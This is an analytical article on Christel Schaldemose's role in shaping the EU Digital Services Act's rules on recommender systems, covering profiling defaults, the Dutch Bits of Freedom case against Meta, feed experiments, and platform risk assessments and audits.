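# Christel Schaldemose on algorithmic accountability and recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

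## What problem did Schaldemose see in platform algorithms?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. It sets duties for services that carry other people's content, from web hosts to social networks, and larger services have more duties. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat and a historian by training, has sat in the European Parliament since 2006 and has been one of its vice-presidents since 2024. In 2021 she became the Parliament's rapporteur for the DSA, so she drafted its position on the bill and led its side in the negotiations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each settle a position and then negotiate a common text. A rapporteur therefore has considerable influence but no final say. Much of the DSA came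 from the Commission, and some of what Schaldemose wanted did not make it into the law.

Schaldemose's concern with algorithms was mostly about recommender systems, which automatically decide which items a user sees and in what order. Examples include social media feeds, suggested videos and product rankings. Many of these systems rely on profiling, which in EU data protection law means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. A feed that profiles its users uses what they have watched or liked to predict what will hold their attention next, which a chronological feed does not need to do. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities raise concerns about the accuracy and transparency of these inferences.

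The strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated as very large. The law professor Steve Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, Google, X, TikTok, Temu and Zalando among the companies concerned. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, designating ChatGPT as a search engine. Nearly half of the companies are not American. Schaldemose's draft would also have covered any platform with an annual EU turnover above €50 million, whatever its number of users.

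### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020. Schaldemose's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2021) followed on 28 May 2021, with 182 amendments. The Parliament's Internal Market Committee adopted a reworked version on 14 December 2021 by 36 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions. Some members thought it too weak. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, called the result "a bark without a bite", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose's draft report on DSA proposal*.

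The full Parliament adopted Schaldemose's report on the DSA proposal on 20 January 2022. Mangin, in *MEPs adopt Christel Schaldemose's report on 'DSA' proposal*, gives the count as 530 to 78, with 80 abstentions. The vote set the Parliament's position but did not make the proposal law. The file then went back to the committee for talks with the Council, according to *Digital Services Act* (2022), an entry in the European Parliament's legislative record.

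Negotiators reached a deal on the DSA in April 2022. The Parliament gave its final approval on 5 July, by 539 votes to 54 with 30 abstentions, and the Council followed on 4 October. The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied to the first group of very large services since late August 2023 and to most others since 17 February 2024. The Commission is now evaluating it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission opened a public call for evidence on 4 December 2026.

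### Hosting a post and amplifying it

Schaldemose gave the fullest account of her reasoning in February 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, which published the transcript as *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator* (2025). She had already made most of the argument in 2021 and 2022.

Schaldemose starts with the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which is older than Facebook and exempted platforms from liability for what their users post. She compares it to Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from suits over users' posts. She notes that the DSA keeps the exemption on the condition that a platform acts once someone notifies it of illegal content. But the DSA changes the treatment of everything a platform does with a post after it goes up, and she argues that the company should answer for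 that.

Schaldemose distinguished between hosting a post and amplifying it. A platform hosts a post by storing it and letting people reach it. It amplifies the post by recommending it to people who did not ask for it, which pushes other posts further down. That ranking is the company's own work, even though a user wrote the post. This view predated her draft, whose passage on how recommender systems amplify messages and stimulate behaviour repeats the Commission's wording. She complained that the Commission had done too little with the idea, and that its proposal lacked "concrete obligations" to prevent the amplification of illegal content.

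Data protection law also gives the distinction some support. The EDPB does not rule out that showing someone specific content through a recommender system can count as a "decision" about that person under the EU's rules on automated decisions, particularly where the consequences are serious. If so, ranking is the platform's own conduct, as Schaldemose's argument requires.

Schaldemose blames platforms' business model for the amplification of harmful content. She says that the ruder a post is, the further it travels. Michigan Public (2021) explained the mechanism when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of internal documents, testified in the US Senate in October 2021. Facebook showed a post to more people when it drew comments, likes and other interactions, whereas a simpler feed would have shown posts in order of time. Haugen told the UK Parliament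 that month that ranking by engagement amplifies divisive and extreme content. In EU Reporter's *It's important to get rid of the pollution in our digital environment*, on the committee vote of December 2021, Schaldemose compares the situation to environmental pollution and says algorithms are "disseminating hatred and division".

This is the least documented part of her case. The explanatory statement to her draft cites no study of amplification, and Haugen's documents concern one company. The claim also combines two propositions, that a ranking rewards reactions and that people react most to anger, and either could be true without the other. A company can check the first in its own code, but the second requires evidence of how people behave, which may well differ between platforms and change from year to year. Her remedy could still be justified if the claim is in some doubt, because it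 requires each platform to find out what its own system does.

### The Haugen example

The harm Schaldemose describes most often is Instagram leading girls from nutrition advice to content about anorexia. In Senate testimony that Laurel Wamsley reported for the American broadcaster NPR, Haugen said that because Instagram ranks posts by engagement, a child who starts with something as harmless as healthy recipes can soon end up looking at "anorexia-promoting content". Schaldemose retold this to Andreas Rogal (2022) of the Parliament Magazine in January 2022, saying that girls looked for help on nutrition and Instagram directed them to recommendations about self-harm and anorexia. She used the example again at CSIS three years later. Haugen's sentence does not mention self-harm, but the mechanism is the same in both versions. Each recommendation follows from the user's last few choices, so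 no single step looks alarming, and the feed ends up far from where the user began.

This can happen without anyone posting illegal content or manipulating the service. The early texts dealt awkwardly with such cases. Recital 57 of the Commission's proposal placed risks to health under "intentional" manipulation of a platform, for instance through fake accounts or bots, and Schaldemose's draft did not change that wording. The scope was clearer by June 2022. The European Parliament's *Internal Market Committee endorses agreement on Digital Services Act*, a summary of the agreed text, includes adverse effects on mental health among the risks that the largest platforms must assess, without requiring manipulation.

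Facebook disputed the story in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2021), denying that its research showed Instagram to be "toxic" for teenage girls and saying that many teenagers found the app helpful in hard moments. Parents in the same article described how the app had directed their children from videos about recipes or exercise to material promoting eating disorders. Both accounts can be true, since an app may help many teenagers and still steer some toward dangerous material. The parents' stories do not establish how many were steered this way, and the number matters for Schaldemose's purposes because the DSA's duty concerns systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large. She accepted this at CSIS, where she spoke of a risk that "many of them" would end up in the same place.

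The DSA's rules on algorithms were proposed before Frances Haugen spoke to the European Parliament, so they were not a response to her. The Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs* records her hearing there on 8 November 2021, more than five months after Schaldemose published her draft. The draft already asked for recommender algorithms that prevent "rabbit holes", and the duty to assess systemic risks dates back further, to the Commission's proposal. Haugen added a case that everyone could picture, five weeks before the committee voted.

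### Checking effects instead of prescribing design

From all this Schaldemose concluded that the companies should have to find and repair the harm. She told Rogal that the law would make very large platforms check the effects of their algorithms and change them where the evidence pointed to harm, rather than list what algorithms may not do. Her reason was speed. When Rogal raised Haugen's point that the platforms' engineers will always be ahead of the legislators, she answered that platforms could not sit and wait three years for the next regulation. Platforms would have to check again whenever the algorithm changed, and the Commission and approved researchers would have access to the process.

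Schaldemose's own draft was less restrained. It proposed that the Commission assess the largest platforms' algorithms against a set of requirements and impose sanctions for failures. It also proposed a "must-carry" obligation, which would have required recommender systems to put trustworthy sources, such as public authorities or scientific sources, first in searches on matters of public interest. Dictating what an algorithm must show is hard to reconcile with the idea of not prescribing. Parliament's summary of the agreed text does not mention this obligation, and the law did not adopt her proposal to switch profiling off by default. The restraint she later praised in the DSA is partly a result of proposals being dropped from her draft.

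### Is it censorship?

The best-known objection to the DSA came from US Vice President JD Vance. In a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he criticised the EU's technology rules, including the DSA (Nover, 2025). The advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes him on the "massive regulations it created about taking down content and policing so-called misinformation". He returned to the theme at the Munich Security Conference a few days later, and at CSIS on 26 February the host, Laura Caroli, raised his phrase "digital censorship" with Schaldemose.

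In Europe too, her draft had raised concerns about free speech. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 responded to it in *Digital Services Act*, objecting to mandatory removal of illegal content within 24 hours, preferential treatment for politicians' speech and the blocking of platforms that fail to comply. But the group welcomed her article on recommender systems as a step away from profiling. Under the committee's text by December 2021, hosts were to act on notices "without undue delay".

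Schaldemose called Vance's charge "completely off". Her reply was based on who defines illegality and who chooses the remedy. She said the DSA does not harmonise what is illegal. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but lawful in Denmark, so if X is notified of such a post, it must remove it in Germany but not in Denmark. She overstated the point when she added that the EU does not say what is illegal, since the Commission's proposal defined illegal content by reference to both EU and national law. However, the DSA itself creates no new category of forbidden speech.

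As a remedy, she invoked an "arm length principle", under which platforms assess their own risks and choose their own measures, and no rule obliges them to check facts. She also said that much of the content Europeans believe EU law has removed broke the platforms' own community standards. She gave no figures, but the grievance about platforms' removals was real. The European Parliament's *Regulate social media platforms to defend democracy, MEPs say* describes a February 2021 debate in which most speakers complained that platforms took down posts and accounts without clear rules. The DSA obliges platforms to give reasons and lets users contest the decision.

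Her closing remark at the event, that American companies had "all welcomed the DSA" while Parliament was working on it, was less convincing. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies in Brussels, supported the Commission's aim in 2021 but called the additions in her draft "unclear, unfair and unworkable".

Schaldemose's own account implies that a duty to reduce the spread of lawful but harmful material affects speech. At CSIS she said that platforms facing a systemic risk need not delete lawful posts, since they could "downgrade" them. Moments later she argued that speech has never been freer, because so many people can now reach such a broad audience with so little effort. If wider reach has made speech freer, then reducing a lawful post's reach takes away some of that freedom.

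On disinformation, Schaldemose wanted more than downgrading. She wanted platforms to try to "get rid of" posts that are real foreign interference or real disinformation, and said it was not up to her to judge which posts those are. Under the arm's-length principle, the platform judges, but the Commission can find its measures inadequate and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Schaldemose said that if X's community notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, prove insufficient, X will have to do something else. The Commission is therefore removed from decisions about individual posts, but less so than she suggested, because a platform that risks a fine has good reason to demote too much.

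A strong answer in Schaldemose's favour is that feeds are not neutral to begin with, because platforms already decide which posts to promote. A post that loses an algorithmic boost also stays up, and anyone who looks can still find it. Much then depends on which measure a platform chooses. Haugen suggested to the European Parliament a limit on how many times users can reshare content, which would slow every post alike without anyone having to decide what is true. She commended the lawmakers for a content-neutral approach, and that description fits measures of this kind. A platform could handle part of the anorexia case in the same way, by limiting how far a feed can narrow to any one theme.

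Schaldemose also wanted platforms not to recommend such material to young people. A recommender system can do this only if someone has first decided which posts count. Few people will object to that decision when it concerns children and self-harm. But the same duty covers disinformation and elections, where the posts are often adults' political speech and the decision is far more open to dispute. Vance's complaint about policing misinformation has some force there, although the DSA's takedown rule applies only to illegal content.

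## What did she want users to see and change in their feeds?

Part of Schaldemose's plan for recommender systems was to tell users how a feed ranks posts and let them refuse the profiling behind it. This did not require anyone to decide which posts are harmful. The Commission's proposal already had a version of this in Article 29, including an option without profiling. Schaldemose replaced that article with a longer one, Article 24a, under which profiling would stay off until the user agreed to it. The final law covers the matter in Articles 27 and 38.

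| | Commission's proposal, Article 29 | Schaldemose's draft, Article 24a | Final DSA, Articles 27 and 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Very large platforms | All online platforms | Article 27: online platforms, except micro and small firms. Article 38: very large platforms and search engines |
| Feed without profiling | At least one, among the options a platform "may have made available" | Mandatory | At least one for each recommender system, on very large services only |
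| Starting setting | Left open | No profiling without consent | Left open |
| What the platform discloses | Main parameters | Criteria, their weights, the goal optimised for, the role of user behaviour | Most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance |
| Switching between options | Easily accessible function | The same, on very large platforms | Function directly accessible where the feed appears |
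| The user's own profile | No rule | Right to view and delete it | No rule |
| Manipulation | No rule | Algorithm must not risk misleading or manipulating users | Separate ban on manipulative interfaces, in Article 25 |
| Trustworthy sources | No rule | First in searches on matters of public interest | No rule |

A company could have read the Commission's wording as a duty to describe whatever options it had, rather than a duty to create one. Schaldemose's draft removed that doubt by requiring profiling to be off by default, which is possible only if a platform has a feed that works without it. Article 38 of the final law also requires such a feed, so it is firmer than the Commission's proposal, though it asks for less than Schaldemose did.

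She wanted the same rules for platforms of every size, arguing that consumers deserve equal protection wherever they are. The law applies this principle to transparency but not to profiling, so a mid-sized app that profiles its users has to explain its ranking but doesn't have to offer a feed without profiling.

Article 27 omits the most useful item on Schaldemose's list of disclosures, the goal for which a platform has optimised its system. That item was still in the committee's text in November 2021, according to Luca Bertuzzi's report for Euractiv, which *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* excerpts. Without it, a video app can truthfully list watch time, likes and language among its criteria without revealing that it has tuned the whole system to keep people watching. The omission was a loss for Schaldemose because the business model she blames shapes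 the ranking through this goal.

The final law also left out the right to view and delete one's profile. EU data protection law gives people general rights to see and erase their data, but making a formal request to a company is much harder than pressing a button next to the feed. Her ban on manipulation became law in a different form. She had aimed it at the algorithm itself, and in her justification she described platforms nudging users toward "unscientific propaganda, abusive content or conspiracy theories" to keep them active. Article 25 instead prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, such as one with a switch that the designers have made hard to find. Like the must-carry obligation, her rule on naming the person responsible for a recommender system did not become law.

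### A new user opens a video app

Suppose Maja, 19, installs a video app that counts as very large. She follows nobody, so the app learns about her from what she watches.

Under the Commission's version of Article 29, the app could start profiling Maja from the first video. To avoid this, she would have to learn that another option exists, perhaps from the terms and conditions, and then find the switch and use it.

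Under Schaldemose's Article 24a, the app would open with videos it had chosen without profiling Maja, such as the day's most watched. It could ask her to consent to profiling, but if she ignored the request, nothing would change. If she agreed and later changed her mind, she could view and delete her profile.

Under the DSA, the app can again show Maja a profiled feed by default. The switch has to be in the part of the app where the videos appear, so she can reach it in a tap or two instead of searching through the settings. But she still has to notice it and want to use it. On an app with five million users, the Commission's text would have given her nothing, while Schaldemose's draft would have given her the same protection as before. The DSA gives her an explanation of the ranking there, but a switch only if the app offers more than one kind of feed.

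A feed without profiling need not be chronological. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of a shop that lists its bestselling products first, without using any data about the visitor. An app could put the most commented videos first without profiling Maja, but if Schaldemose is right about what people react to, this would still favour videos that make people angry. The option would therefore help more with the anorexia example, which depends on the user's own history, than with the spread of hatred.

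### The defeat of the default

The proposal to switch profiling off by default failed in the committee negotiations in the autumn of 2021. Bertuzzi reported that the members instead revised Article 29 to require very large platforms to provide at least one option without profiling.

Some in the industry opposed even this. In December 2021 the Disruptive Competition Project's *How The Digital Services Act Could Change What Europeans See Online* compared finding content without recommendations to using a massive library without librarians. It argued that switching off personalisation by default would be costly to engineer and would make some platforms useless. On safety, it argued that platforms use recommender systems to demote divisive material, hold back spam and promote health authorities, so a child whose feed wasn't based on profiling might come across something inappropriate.

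The usefulness of personalisation justifies offering it more than it justifies turning it on by default, since anyone who wants it could consent in seconds. The case for having it on by default is strongest for an app like Maja's, where a new user has no friends or followed accounts to fill the feed.

The safety argument rests on a confusion between judging a post and judging the person who sees it. A platform can recognise spam or a false health claim and demote it for everybody without knowing anything about the viewer. Children are a harder case because the platform needs to know that the viewer is a child. In its 2025 response to the EDPB's draft guidelines, Meta explained that it has to store ages to show younger teenagers fewer diet tips than older teenagers. But age is a single fact, and a filter that uses it does not need a record of everything the child has watched.

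### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The most detailed test of Articles 27 and 38 so far comes from the Netherlands. In September 2025, before the parliamentary election of 29 October, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered feeds without profiling, but according to *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, it hid the option behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section.

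On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that choosing a feed takes a deliberate act, so a user who moves from one section to another has not chosen to go back to profiling. It also reasoned that making people repeat the choice each time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices across sections and sessions, and to make the option directly accessible on the Facebook home page, in Reels (the short-video section of both services) and on Instagram's Android home page. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

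Meta argued that any measures should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That may be too strong, since a company that only wanted more time would have made the same arguments. But Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, so its estimate was much too long. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court had suspended enforcement until the end of December, so the changes came too late for the vote that had made the case urgent.

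The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA and said it would contest that finding in full proceedings, so the only ruling on the breach is the lower court's provisional one. The appeal judges also rejected a complaint that the small arrow beside "For You" on Instagram was too obscure, finding that users recognise drop-down menus. They did not consider the missing features, because Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on them.

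Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. About 4% of users were still waiting for the new interface in March. By August, Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The organisation had tested the apps for months and found it hard to tell non-compliance from a bug or from Meta's practice of showing different designs to different groups of users. This suggests that outsiders will struggle to check compliance with such duties even when a court has specified them.

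The orders cover only Dutch users. Meta maintains that the Commission and other European-level regulators should decide the question. Fabbri noted in July 2026 that the Commission had still not published an official interpretation of the rule on switching. The same month, The Good Lobby (2026), an advocacy group, complained that the Commission was leaving Article 38 dormant and publicly asked Schaldemose for her view.

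### The data protection route

The EDPB has come close to reviving Schaldemose's default through data protection law. In its consultation draft, the EDPB (2025) wrote that very large platforms should present both kinds of feed equally when someone first uses the service, without nudging the user toward profiling. Platforms may profile a user for recommendations only after the user has chosen profiling. Maja would then see the two options side by side before her first video.

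Meta objected that the DSA requires only that an option exist and be accessible, and that the EDPB was creating obligations through guidance. Meta's reading of the DSA is hard to dispute, because Parliament considered a consent rule in 2021 and dropped it. But the EDPB relied on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to build data protection into their default settings. Schaldemose's draft relied on the same principle of data protection by default.

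The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to the draft, more than half of them from companies and business associations. In the final guidelines, adopted on 17 September 2026, it kept the rules on equal presentation and against nudging. It also told platforms to honour a user's choice, as the Amsterdam court had ordered. The summary of the final text does not repeat the requirement of prior choice, but a platform can hardly preselect one option if it truly presents both equally. The guidelines reflect how the authorities interpret the law, and a court may interpret it differently.

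The EDPB also kept its position that a platform should stop profiling people while they use the feed without profiling. Meta had objected that the personalised feed would get worse for users who switch between the two. It probably would, but a platform that keeps building a profile in the background is still profiling those users, even if it temporarily stops using the profile to choose what they see.

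It is not clear how many people use these options. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research covering, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether users will use the control they have won.

### What happens when people switch

Experiments have mostly compared algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, the most common alternative. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and published their results in 2023. According to Bocconi University's summary, they found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. This seemed to weaken the case for a chronological option, but such studies could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the experiment started, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic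 feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with a 2023 experiment conducted without the platform's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Because some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

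Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, and neither change affected which party people identified with. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and continued to do so after returning to the chronological feed.

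This result supports Schaldemose's proposed default over the option that became law. Article 38 mainly helps people who have already used a profiled feed and want to leave it, but in this experiment leaving did not undo the feed's effects. A default without profiling would have protected people before they were exposed. Deleting the profile, as Schaldemose also proposed, would not have solved the problem either, because users would still follow the accounts they had chosen. The experiment is an imperfect guide to how a default would affect new users, because the people who started on X's chronological feed were already active on the platform and may differ from someone who has just installed an app.

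The experiment also shows why platforms resist such a default, since engagement rose when users moved to the algorithmic feed. That advantage may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the opposite switch, to a chronological feed, treating a user as someone's follower if they had retweeted that person in the previous month. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months.

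The evidence from X is mixed on whether algorithms favour better content, as the industry argued in 2021. For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers observed users for a week, then restricted each of them to one timeline for a week and to the other for the next. The algorithmic timeline carried less news but of higher quality, which supports the industry's argument. Participants' attitudes barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm demoted traditional news outlets and promoted activists, which is not what the industry had described. The two findings are compatible if the algorithm replaces some news with other kinds of political posts.

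All these studies measured politics or news, and a shift in adults' opinions about inflation is weak evidence about how Instagram could lead a girl toward anorexia. But the X results do suggest a general mechanism, in which an algorithmic feed changes what people seek out and the change persists after they stop using that feed. A teenager who had started following accounts about extreme dieting would still see their posts after switching to a chronological feed.

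Changing the ranking itself may do more for people who never change their settings, though someone then has to judge the posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to raise or lower the amount of antidemocratic and hostile partisan content in 1,256 people's algorithmic feeds on X for ten days. This affected how participants felt about their political opponents, and seeing more of this content immediately made them sadder and angrier.

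## How were the algorithms to be examined?

A user who switches off profiling changes only their own feed, so finding out how a ranking affects everyone else requires examining the system itself. Schaldemose's draft would have given much of that work to the Commission. Under the DSA as adopted, each very large platform first examines itself, and an audit firm then checks its work. Regulators and approved researchers can request data, and the Commission can intervene at any point.

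| Duty or power | Who acts | When | What it produces | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, Article 34 | The platform | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks | A report, plus supporting documents that the platform keeps for at least three years | The Commission and the national regulator in full; the public later, with redactions |
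| Mitigation, Article 35 | The platform | After identifying a risk | Changes to the service and an account of them | The same |
| Independent audit, Article 37 | An outside firm, at the platform's expense | Every year | An audit report, and the platform's response to any recommendations | The same |
| Data access, Article 40 | National regulators, the Commission and vetted researchers | On request | Data and, for regulators, explanations of algorithms | Whoever made the request; researchers must publish their findings |
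| Inspection, Article 69 | The Commission | When it decides to inspect | Copies of records and explanations from staff | The Commission |
| Monitoring, Article 72 | The Commission | At any time | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations | The Commission and any experts it appoints |

The national regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator, which applies the DSA in its member state. For most of the largest platforms, this is the Irish coordinator, because their EU headquarters are in Ireland.

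### What the draft would have changed

Article 33a of the draft, "Algorithm accountability", would have obliged very large platforms to give the Commission the information needed to assess their automated decision-making. The Commission would have examined how the platform used an algorithm, whether it complied with EU law, how it affected fundamental rights and society, and whether the platform's safeguards were adequate. If the assessment was negative, the platform would have had two weeks to provide an explanation.

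The draft article would have taken the first judgement of an algorithm away from the company that profits from it. But it didn't specify how often assessments should take place or what counted as an acceptable "social effect". Because the draft also extended the strictest duties to platforms with far fewer users, the Commission would probably have had to examine far more companies than it supervises now. The final law has no such article. By January 2022 Schaldemose was defending a different arrangement. She told Rogal that "we have placed the obligation with the platforms".

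Her amendments on data access were more successful. Amendment 138 would have given the Commission and the coordinators access to "data and algorithms", but Article 40 kept the narrower wording, which covers only data. Under Article 72, the Commission can still order a platform to provide access to its algorithms, but this power was already in the Commission's proposal and Schaldemose did not change it. Amendment 139 would have made platforms explain the design and functioning of their algorithms if the coordinator asked. Article 40 requires this and also makes them explain the algorithms' logic and testing, and it lets the Commission ask too.

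Amendment 140 proposed letting civil society organisations apply for non-public data alongside universities and requiring all applicants to disclose their funding. The disclosure rule became law, as the Croatian regulator HAKOM notes in *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. Parliament's position of January 2022 still admitted non-profit organisations, but the final law gives them access to non-public data only if they count as research organisations. Other researchers at non-profit bodies can use a separate route to access only publicly accessible data, which the Romanian regulator ANCOM describes in *Researchers’ access to data*.

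Schaldemose made only small changes to the risk-assessment article. She added consumer protection to the rights that platforms must consider, and she added the platforms' terms and conditions to the factors they must examine. Both additions have counterparts in the final law. She proposed no change to the article on audits or to the recitals that explain it.

### Platforms assess themselves

Article 34 requires a platform to assess how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, and how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising, terms and data practices contribute. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. In the anorexia case, Instagram would have to ask how often its ranking leads teenagers toward such material, and might then have to change the ranking.

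Each platform also decides how to measure its risks. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which reviewed the risk reports of eight platforms, notes that regulators had given no guidance on method, so each company used its own. Only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, reported in the same way. As a result, a reader can't easily tell whether one platform is riskier than another or measured risk differently.

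According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, civil society groups found that the first round of risk assessment reports did not sufficiently analyse how features such as recommendation algorithms shape risks, and lacked robust data on whether the remedies worked. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* reached much the same conclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) then reviewed three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and was still asking platforms for information to substantiate their claims.

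Liberties and EPD, two European organisations that work on civil liberties and democracy, examined the second set of public reports, from November 2025, for seven services including LinkedIn and Google Search. EPD's summary, *The Digital Services Act*, reports "no meaningful evolution" in how the companies describe and address threats to elections and civic discourse. These reviewers want stricter regulation, and each looked at only some of the risks. But any reader can check whether a report supports its claims with data.

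The risk reports published in late 2026 show more change on child safety. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Snapchat's report added new risks, including the recruitment of children into crime. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating the company over images from its own chatbot, Grok.

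The progress on child safety fits poorly with Schaldemose's argument that platforms should find the harms themselves instead of waiting for legislators, because platforms seem to have improved most where the Commission had told them what it expected. Outside pressure appears to have less effect. Civil society groups interviewed for the DSA Observatory's *Who speaks and who is heard?* (2026) considered lobbying platforms the least useful way to influence risk management, and many saw more promise in lawsuits.

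### What the auditors check

For each duty, an auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal.

The first audits mostly checked procedures. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from 2024, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. On systemic risk, the auditors generally asked whether a platform had documented a process and linked its risks to remedies, but they did not ask whether it had found the right risks. Most of their opinions were favourable.

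The auditors also did not vouch for the algorithms. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY, in its report on YouTube, gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". EY's reason was that algorithms may not always work as intended, but that is a reason to test them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

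EY had agreed with Meta not to offer legal interpretations. An auditor under that restriction can confirm that users have a way to turn off profiling, but not that it does what the law requires. EY raised no objection to Facebook and Instagram returning users from the feed without profiling to the profiled one, although campaigners had already complained about it. The Amsterdam court ruled against the same practice in October 2025.

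Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on recommender systems, advertising and the protection of minors. They found that an auditor's openness about gaps in its evidence could count against the platform. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion after admitting that it lacked the evidence to establish whether the platform's feed options had worked throughout the audit period. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion, saying that its options influenced recommendations but publishing no measure of how much. The researchers read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

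Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. An auditor could open an account as a 14-year-old, watch recipe videos and count how many later recommendations concern extreme dieting. This would test for the harm that Schaldemose described instead of examining the paperwork about it, though the auditor would have to repeat the test as the algorithm changed.

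KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round and finds that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%. On mitigation, 30% of the opinions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative, while in 17% of cases the auditor could not reach a conclusion. The recommender-system duties received no negative opinions, compared with 13% to 25% a year earlier, depending on the duty. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, but its figures are a simple count. It is less clear how much a favourable opinion can be relied on, given that these reports appeared less than two months after the Amsterdam ruling.

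### Who chooses the auditor?

In the year before an audit and the year after it, the DSA bars the audit firm from selling the platform other services related to the matters it audits. It also bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the firm.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to issue negative opinions on systemic risk. According to Albert, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affects those risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach, and FTI criticised X for treating this only as a remedy without considering that it might also create risks. X declined to follow the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit.

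BDO reached no conclusion on the duties for which the Commission was investigating X. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends this approach because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. For the same reason, EY had skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including the core duties on systemic risk. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for such gaps. An auditor can judge the evidence it has, as FTI did. Otherwise, platforms avoid audit conclusions on the duties regulators have most reason to suspect them of breaching.

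Changing auditors does not prove that X wanted a milder opinion, since AliExpress also changed firms and some EU audit rules require rotation. A critical auditor can also keep its client. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe alternatives. So even an independent audit may change little unless the Commission acts on it.

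Schaldemose's draft would not have fixed this problem, because it left the audit article unchanged. But its Article 33a would have added an examiner that the platform could neither pay nor replace.

### The "black box" in real time

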